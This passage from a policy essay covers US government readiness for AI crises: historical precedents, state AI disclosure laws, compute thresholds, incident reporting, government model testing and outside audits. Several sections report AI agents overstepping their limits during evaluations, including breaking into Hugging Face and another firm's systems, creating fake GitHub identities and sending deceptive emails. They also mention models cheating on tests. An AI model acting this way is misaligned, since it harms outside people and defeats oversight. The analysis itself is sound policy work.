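When an ordinary American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can take it over, protect its depositors, and sell or close it in an orderly way. In 2008 no agency could do the same for an investment bank. Officials noticed this in March, when the Federal Reserve had to support JPMorgan Chase's takeover of Bear Stearns. Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson endorsed a new wind-down procedure, but ABC7 New York reported that Congress had too much other business and was unlikely to act that year. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, and the financial crisis became much worse.

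Congress created the procedure in July 2010, about 22 months later, as part of a large overhaul of financial regulation. Bernanke told a commission investigating the crisis that Bear Stearns, Lehman and the insurer AIG would all have been suitable for it, according to American Banker's *Bernanke*.

Scholars disagree about whether a lack of legal authority explains why Lehman was not rescued, so the case is weaker evidence for creating powers in advance than it first appears. Bernanke said that the Fed could not legally rescue the firm because Lehman did not have enough collateral for a loan. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, the economist Laurence Ball (2016) examined the records of the official investigations and concluded that Bernanke was wrong. He estimates that Lehman needed $88 billion in overnight loans and had at least $131 billion in assets that the Fed would have accepted as collateral.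 He also found no sign that officials discussing a loan before the bankruptcy thought the law prevented one. In his view, they were influenced by the politics of bailouts and did not fully anticipate the damage.

Others dispute this. Philip Wallach, writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the Fed may lend only against collateral it believes is sound, so it could not legally lend to Lehman once it judged the firm deeply insolvent. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy* questions whether the firm was solvent and whether rescuing it would have limited the crisis.

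The two sides disagree about lending, and neither claims that the government had a proper way to close an investment bank. A loan could at most have bought time to find a buyer or wind the firm down. But if Laurence Ball is right about the officials' motives, they might not have used a wind-down power even if they'd had one. Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC, made a similar point about the 2010 law in testimony reported by the Associated Press: "The tools are there. The regulators have to use them."

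IndyMac, a bank that failed in July 2008, went through the FDIC's existing procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Lehman Brothers and IndyMac* compares its failure with Lehman's in the same year. Having a procedure ready probably helped, but Lehman was far larger and had many more ties to other financial firms, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in damage came from the law.

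During the six months between Bear Stearns and Lehman, two of the most powerful officials in the country identified the missing authority and asked for it, but Congress did not provide it until after the crisis. This is also evidence against the view that governments fail to prepare mainly because they cannot see what is coming.

### The PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Congress can therefore act much faster than it did after the January 6 attack. According to gabsherm, surveillance proposals that had lacked enough political support formed the core of the act. He offers this as an example of successful preparation, and it did succeed for the officials who wanted those powers.

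Some of the powers applied well beyond terrorism. One section let investigators in any federal criminal case search a property and notify the owner later. By 2013, less than 1% of requests for such searches involved terrorism and most involved drugs, according to federal court statistics. Another section made it easier to obtain business records, and the government later used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it could not identify any threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended that form of bulk collection in 2015.

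Expiry dates gave only limited protection. Congress had set 16 of the USA PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

In both 1962 and 2001, the public was frightened, Congress was under pressure to act, and proposals were already available. But the 1962 proposals had received much more public examination. Kefauver's hearings had run for more than two years before the thalidomide story broke, which gave his opponents time to object. In 2001, Congress held few hearings on the bill. This difference complicates Winter and Bullock's decision to leave major emergency powers out of their AI program, because other people may have drafts of such powers ready, and Congress may see those drafts for the first time during a crisis.

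### Preparations that history leaves out

All four cases are well known because a disaster happened. Historians have much less reason to study a bill that went unused for 30 years, or an office that prepared for an emergency that never came. Advocates also tend to choose examples in which preparation worked. A fair test would compare many crises, with and without preparation, and include preparations that nobody used. The four cases don't allow that comparison, so they are weak evidence of how often preparation is worth the effort.

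The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign is one well-documented failure. After a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, the federal government planned to vaccinate the whole country. The World Health Organization recommended more caution, but President Gerald Ford, who was running for election, reportedly pushed for speed. After millions of people had been vaccinated, reports suggested that the vaccine might be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can lead to paralysis. The pandemic never arrived. According to FDLI, the policy analysts Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg called the episode a disaster of policymaking, but worried that people would learn from it only to fear acting too quickly.

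A narrower lesson is that having a vaccine ready is different from giving it to everyone. The government could have made the vaccine and held it until the virus spread, which would have cost money but exposed far fewer people to side effects. Hiring AI experts in advance differs from imposing restrictions in advance in the same way. The distinction is less helpful for legal powers, because officials may use those for reasons unrelated to the original danger.

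### How much time an AI crisis would allow

Of the four laws, only the Project BioShield Act was in force before the crisis described here. Congress passed the other three too late for the crises that prompted them. The maker of thalidomide had already withdrawn its American application by October 1962, the PATRIOT Act could only affect later attacks, and the 2010 law was meant for the next failing firm. These laws might have reduced future harm, but officials dealing with the original crises had to rely on the powers they already had.

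Preparation matters more for AI because a serious incident could be over much sooner. A cyberattack by AI agents might do most of its damage within hours or days, and a government cannot recall a stolen model once copies have spread. Even if Congress moved as fast as it did in 2001, it would be weeks too late. Draft bills would still influence the government's later response, but only existing powers, and people who knew how to use them, could help contain the incident.

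The Covid tests suggest that even strong legal powers might not be enough. The FDA authorized the first test in one day but took more than two weeks to learn how few public laboratories could use it. An AI agency with such powers could make the same kind of mistake if it depended on one company's account of an incident or on one method of testing models.

Some AI crises would develop more slowly. A series of smaller incidents might give governments months of warning, as the collapse of Bear Stearns did before Lehman's. But in 2008, Congress did not pass a law for winding down failing financial firms in the six months between the two collapses, even though both the Treasury and the Fed supported one.

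## Disclosure laws: who is covered and what must be reported

A disclosure law requires AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to tell the government when something goes seriously wrong. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one. These laws are the main groundwork for governing advanced AI that American statute now contains, but none of them lets the state stop a model.

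California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required the largest developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the biggest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the new bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

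California's governor approved the lighter bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, less than nine months after its introduction on January 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a revised version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The revision replaced much of the text with language from California's law. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

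### The compute threshold

All three laws apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the number to the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order. A developer can estimate where a model will fall before training it, using a standard formula:

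training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion (10¹²) active parameters on 20 trillion (2 × 10¹³) tokens. The total is 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only that fraction, called the active parameters.

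With 15 trillion tokens, the same model would take 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and fall below the threshold. However, the laws also count the developer's later changes to the model, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Another 0.2 × 10²⁶ operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, so a developer can cross the threshold months after the first training run ends. The New York law does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

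A fixed computing threshold goes out of date in two ways. First, training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer could match a 2026 model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations with one that took 0.5 × 10²⁶ in 2028, and the law would not cover the newer model even though it was just as dangerous. Second, cheaper chips bring more companies over the threshold, including some that are well behind the leaders.

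The first problem was visible before SB 53 took effect. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models were below it, although CAISI's tests indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

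### Regulating companies by size or spending

Legislators can also define coverage by the company instead of the model. The three states do this in part by applying their heavier duties only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A company cannot escape this test by training more efficiently. But a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very powerful model and avoid most of the duties.

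A test based on spending would catch that laboratory. New York's original bill had one, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing and exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The final version instead follows California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The cost of a single training run has the same weakness as compute, since better methods reduce both. A company's total yearly spending on AI research would probably be more stable, because leading developers tend to put any savings into training better models. But it would be harder to check, since companies have some freedom in what they count as research.

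Another remedy is to let an agency update the definition. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of "large developer" by rule, according to the California State Assembly. Under the final law, the California Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year from 2027, which the legislature would have to pass. New York's AI office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and add reporting requirements, but the statute sets the compute and revenue figures. All three states would therefore need to pass another law to correct an outdated threshold, a situation Winter and Bullock wanted legislators to avoid.

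### What developers must publish

The duties depend on a shared definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

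A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* list the same ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. The framework must also address risks from the company's internal use of its models. This matters because developers often use a new model in their own research well before customers can use it. Every three months, or on another schedule they arrange, large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of these risks.

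Frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new model by the day of its release. Smaller developers have to report little more than the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results. They can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

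The laws let each company decide how much risk is too much, and the state can penalize a company for breaking its own limits. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a specific promise is easier to break than a general one. New York tries to counter this by requiring a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while Illinois requires it only to say how the company "approaches" them. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently relax a limit, release a model that the old limit would have ruled out, and explain the change a few weeks later.

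The main differences between the laws are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
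| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes, for employees who work on these risks | None | Yes, for employees who work on these risks |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| First official summary of incidents | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

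Illinois is the only one of the three that also requires outside audits.

### Incident reports

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which New York and Illinois define in the same way as California:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
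- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under this definition until someone was hurt.

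The definition failed its first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply and that Wiener, the senator who wrote it, considered this a mistake. A break-in at another company can be a serious warning without injuring anyone or causing $1 billion in damage.

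When the definition applies, the deadline depends partly on what starts the reporting period. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering the incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first in practice, so a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its conclusion. Illinois uses the same "reasonable belief" test. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

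The reports are confidential. California, for instance, exempts them from its public-records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the text at Counsel Stack. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to describe their failures fully, but it also means that the public, other developers and most researchers learn about an incident only through an anonymized annual summary, unless the company or someone else discloses it.

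### Whistleblower protection

Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company has ignored its framework or failed to report an incident. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who raise such concerns. The July 2025 draft also protected contractors, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had sought.

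The Illinois General Assembly adopted a similarly narrow rule. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority over the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the company has violated the act. Employees who report such a danger are protected even if the company has broken no law, as Winter and Bullock recommended. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers who are not accused in them.

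The obvious gap in these whistleblower protections is that they leave out people with no formal responsibility for safety. An engineer who trains models, or a contractor who tests them, could also discover a danger. Illinois leaves its general whistleblower statute in place for other employees, but such laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what would worry an AI researcher is legal. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

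### Fines

New York's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but this provision sets no fine for them.

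These fines are tiny for the companies concerned. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes and $3 million in about 23 minutes. The original RAISE bill had penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports, but even $30 million is less than four hours of revenue.

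New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their major owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the AI office's costs, before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a license, except that the act gives the office no criteria for turning a company away. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so a developer that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the costs.

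Delaying a major release by one day to comply could cost a company far more than any of these fines, so the penalties alone are unlikely to change its decision. Bad publicity, worried customers and other lawsuits probably matter more. The acts leave existing legal remedies intact, and if a company breaks a promise it has published, the promise could be useful evidence in a case under another law.

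### What the laws have produced so far

By early December 2026, only California's law, SB 53, had taken effect, and it had been in force for eleven months. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Its effect on publication is hard to isolate because the largest developers had already published frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023, and the New York Legislature described publication as an established industry practice in its findings.

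The number of incidents developers have reported is not yet public. The first summary from California's Office of Emergency Services to the legislature is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A low number could mean that few serious incidents occurred, that companies failed to report them, or that most incidents fell outside the definition, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

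No fine under SB 53 had been publicly reported by then either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An early dispute went much as the group expected. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework appeared to require for models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but acknowledged that its wording was ambiguous.

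The dispute is some evidence for both sides of the argument about disclosure. Outsiders could compare the company's conduct with its promise only because both were public. But the company had written the promise and was now also interpreting it. A single contested case is little evidence of how well companies generally keep to their frameworks, and independent researchers cannot see the confidential reports that might help answer that question.

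California's government has concluded that disclosure is not enough. Newsom had said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting proposals appeared in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards set by the state, independent testing, wider incident reporting and authority to order an emergency shutdown. Most of these recommendations would need new legislation.

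### The objection that disclosure stops nothing

Taken literally, the objection is correct. A developer could find that its model substantially helps people build biological weapons, decide that the risk is acceptable under a permissive framework, publish a summary of the finding and release the model. It would have complied with all three laws. The state could sue if the developer lied about the risk, but not because the risk was too high.

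Defenders of disclosure see it as a source of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. Disclosure is meant to ease this dilemma by producing facts while stronger rules are still under discussion. Those facts would be useful for almost any other policy. A legislature needs to know which models to license, an agency ordering a company to withdraw a model needs grounds that a court will uphold, and a judge considering an injunction will ask for evidence of harm.

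Disclosure laws are worth having, but the present ones collect too few of the right facts. California changed its policy after incidents that developers and others had made public, at least one of which SB 53 did not require anyone to report. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept quiet, the state might not have known that it needed to respond. Reports of near misses are especially valuable because they reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses from pilots and others since 1976, but the AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred.

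This fault is fairly easy to fix. A better definition would include thefts of model weights, unauthorized access to other organizations' computers and failed attempts to contain a model, whether or not anyone was hurt. New York may be able to add some of these without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lets the state's AI office consider further reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. California's proposals would also expand reporting, and Singer and colleagues urge the state to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Reporting more incidents would take some of companies' staff time, and agencies would have to sort the important reports from the trivial ones.

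Faster reporting deadlines would be of limited help, because an attack by AI agents could be over within hours. A report filed after 72 hours, let alone 15 days, is mainly useful for preventing the next attack. To contain an incident in progress, officials need a direct line to the developer and some power to act.

They also need to be able to judge what the developer tells them. A company might claim in a quarterly summary that its internal agents pose little danger, and an emergency management agency with no AI specialists could not know whether to believe it. The FDA's mistaken picture of early Covid testing showed how much this can matter. Someone in government, or someone independent whom the government trusts, still has to test the claims that developers disclose.

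## Government testing, outside audits and the staff to run them

Two government bodies do much of the official testing of frontier models. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the US Commerce Department. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Neither can stop a release or force a company to hand over a model, so before release they test only what developers agree to show them.

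The American body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and shifted its focus to national security and foreign models. Its newest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), matches an order of September 29, 2026, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". NIST's pages still use both CAISI and CAISSI.

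### How a pre-release test works

The developer and the testers first agree on access and confidentiality. Testers usually send requests to the model over the internet, much as customers do, and the developer keeps the weights. For some tests the developer also supplies a version without safeguards, because testers cannot measure how well a model can answer questions about pathogens if its safeguards block the answers.

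Most tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, the ability to act without supervision, and how easily users can get around the safeguards. For weapons, testers try to measure "uplift", or how much better people do a task with the model than similar people do without it. NIST has published draft guidance on measuring uplift and is taking comments until February 22, 2027.

Running the tests takes skill. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, explains that a model's performance depends increasingly on the software and tools around it, so testers have to experiment to find out what it can do at its best. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because it might have solved a problem by trying every possible answer, or failed because the question was flawed. CAISI has published research on models that cheat on such tests.

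Even careful testers can miss a rare ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. Testers who try the task 100 times have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A criminal who tries 5,000 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers have often had only days or a few weeks with a model, so failing to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence of safety than finding one is of danger.

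The developer sees the findings and decides what to do about them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's staff later found two previously unknown security flaws in the released version. They could take over a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with an attack on the model itself. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. Voluntary testing worked well here, but OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate, since the repair was cheap and the flaws put its own customers at risk. If testers found that a finished model substantially helped people make biological weapons, a proper repair might cost the company months of revenue, and the testing agreements would not oblige it to delay release until the repair was done.

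Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access during cybersecurity evaluations and turned off important safeguards. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The institute responded by building new network controls and real-time monitoring, which it should have had before the test. Testers of models that can hack need containment at least as good as the developers', though the developers' own containment had also failed.

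### Staff, money and legal standing

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in the 2026 fiscal year, by IFP's count. Congress appropriated $10 million of this, and the rest was a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for roughly 43 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

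UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. DSIT plans to cut its funding to £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That is still about five times CAISI's budget, although the UK government is much smaller than the US government.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the White House asks of it in the 2025 AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. Rep. Obernolte thinks the center needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) describes the administration's request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, which would cover little more than the minimal version. Officials prepared the request before the spring's most capable hacking models came out.

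IFP built its estimate of what CAISI needs, $84 million or about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, from particular tasks and the staff each would require. It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. This larger figure is a poor guide because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

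CAISI's legal position is as fragile as its budget. The Commerce Department set it up, so a secretary could redirect or close it without asking Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved Obernolte's bill on June 25, 2026, to write the center into law, but committee approval is an early step. The federal frontier AI bills would go further and give the government the power to require testing.

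### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's June order moved the most sensitive testing toward the security agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified test of how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
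2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool.

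The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to partners, and the public might have to wait longer. The classified test covers only cyber abilities, so a model could be excellent at designing pathogens and still fall outside the definition. The order does not name CAISI. The agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the NSA decides which models are covered.

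The order rules out mandatory licensing, but *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that an order "voluntary in form" still sets up a substantial system for reviewing models. Like most executive orders, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer would need some other law to sue under if a review ran past 30 days or an official leaked the company's secrets.

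The agencies finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The White House intended to share the details only with companies that might take part, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling". On September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter asking the president to release the framework. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) confirmed the next day that he had not.

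Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Nolan found that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing thought officials had not clearly defined either condition. Several officials share the review, and no single agency is in charge. Companies should submit models that are almost ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees have limited access to it. The limit on employee access may be the most valuable rule, because it addresses the risk that a company will use a dangerous model internally before anyone outside has examined it.

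Leaving out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to defend. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't withdraw the model as it could a closed one, so testing can prevent harm only if it happens before release. The framework could not have made Chinese companies submit their open-weight models, but it could have included those from American companies.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

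On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with Trump on the companies' own controls, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

The accord asks each company to adopt controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the people in charge enough authority to stop models from hacking. An external auditor would assess whether the controls work, and a committee of the board would review the reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) found in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already did some of this or had promised to. The accord leaves room for later legislation, since "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and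 regulations". On the same day, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI.

Self-policing has some value. The day before the signing, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But that decision was voluntary, and a competitor with the same evidence could have gone ahead.

In early October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for answering questions about how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study from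 the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models.

The task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines in December. Stan lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor can see, and when the work must finish |
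| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How distant the dates on the timeline can be |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum is |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if a company misses the aim |

A company could meet all of these voluntary deadlines by hiring a firm, announcing a slow timeline and writing an easy standard. The deadline for choosing auditors falls six weeks before the task force's 120 days end, so companies may sign contracts before the government has decided which risks matter most.

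The dates still have some value. By early January, reporters and legislators can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have broken a public promise. It will be much harder for them to find out whether the audit is any good.

### Outside audits and who pays for them

A tester finds out what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether a company has done what it promised. An auditor of a frontier developer might read internal test results, interview safety staff, and check whether anyone released a model before the tests the company's framework requires. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Audits could help clarify disputes like the one between OpenAI and the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor could look at evidence that outsiders never see. But an audit cannot make up for a permissive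 framework, since it checks only whether the company followed the framework it has.

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports serious problems may lose the client, and one known to be strict may struggle to find others. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while approving its accounts, and both firms collapsed after Enron's accounting fraud came out. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities, and the banks selling those securities paid for the ratings.

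Good experimental evidence indicates that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors assigned this way were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less.

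Similar rules could work for AI. A state could charge developers a fee, choose the auditors itself and recheck a sample of their work. It could also ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, as Congress largely did for accountants after Enron. But rechecking an AI audit would be less conclusive than measuring a chimney's smoke a second time, because competent people can disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Rechecks would therefore catch invented test results more easily than consistent leniency.

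In practice, few organizations can audit frontier models. Many of the people who understand the models well enough to do so have worked for the developers or hope to. Outside firms also make mistakes. Nolan reports that one, Irregular, misconfigured a cybersecurity test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, accidentally giving the model internet access. The model then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorized changes.

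Some proposals would give a larger role to private bodies called independent verification organizations. The government would set the goals and license several of these organizations, and each would write detailed standards and certify the developers that met them. Certified developers might get some protection from lawsuits. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the attorney general designate these organizations. Supporters expect them to update standards faster than a government agency could and to pay experts more than a government can.

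The conflict of interest would be worse here than in an ordinary audit because the organization would both write and apply the standard. If developers could choose among several organizations, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient. The government would need its own experts to notice this and revoke that organization's license, so, as Winter and Bullock argue, private regulation still depends on a capable public office.

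### What a regulator needs to act quickly

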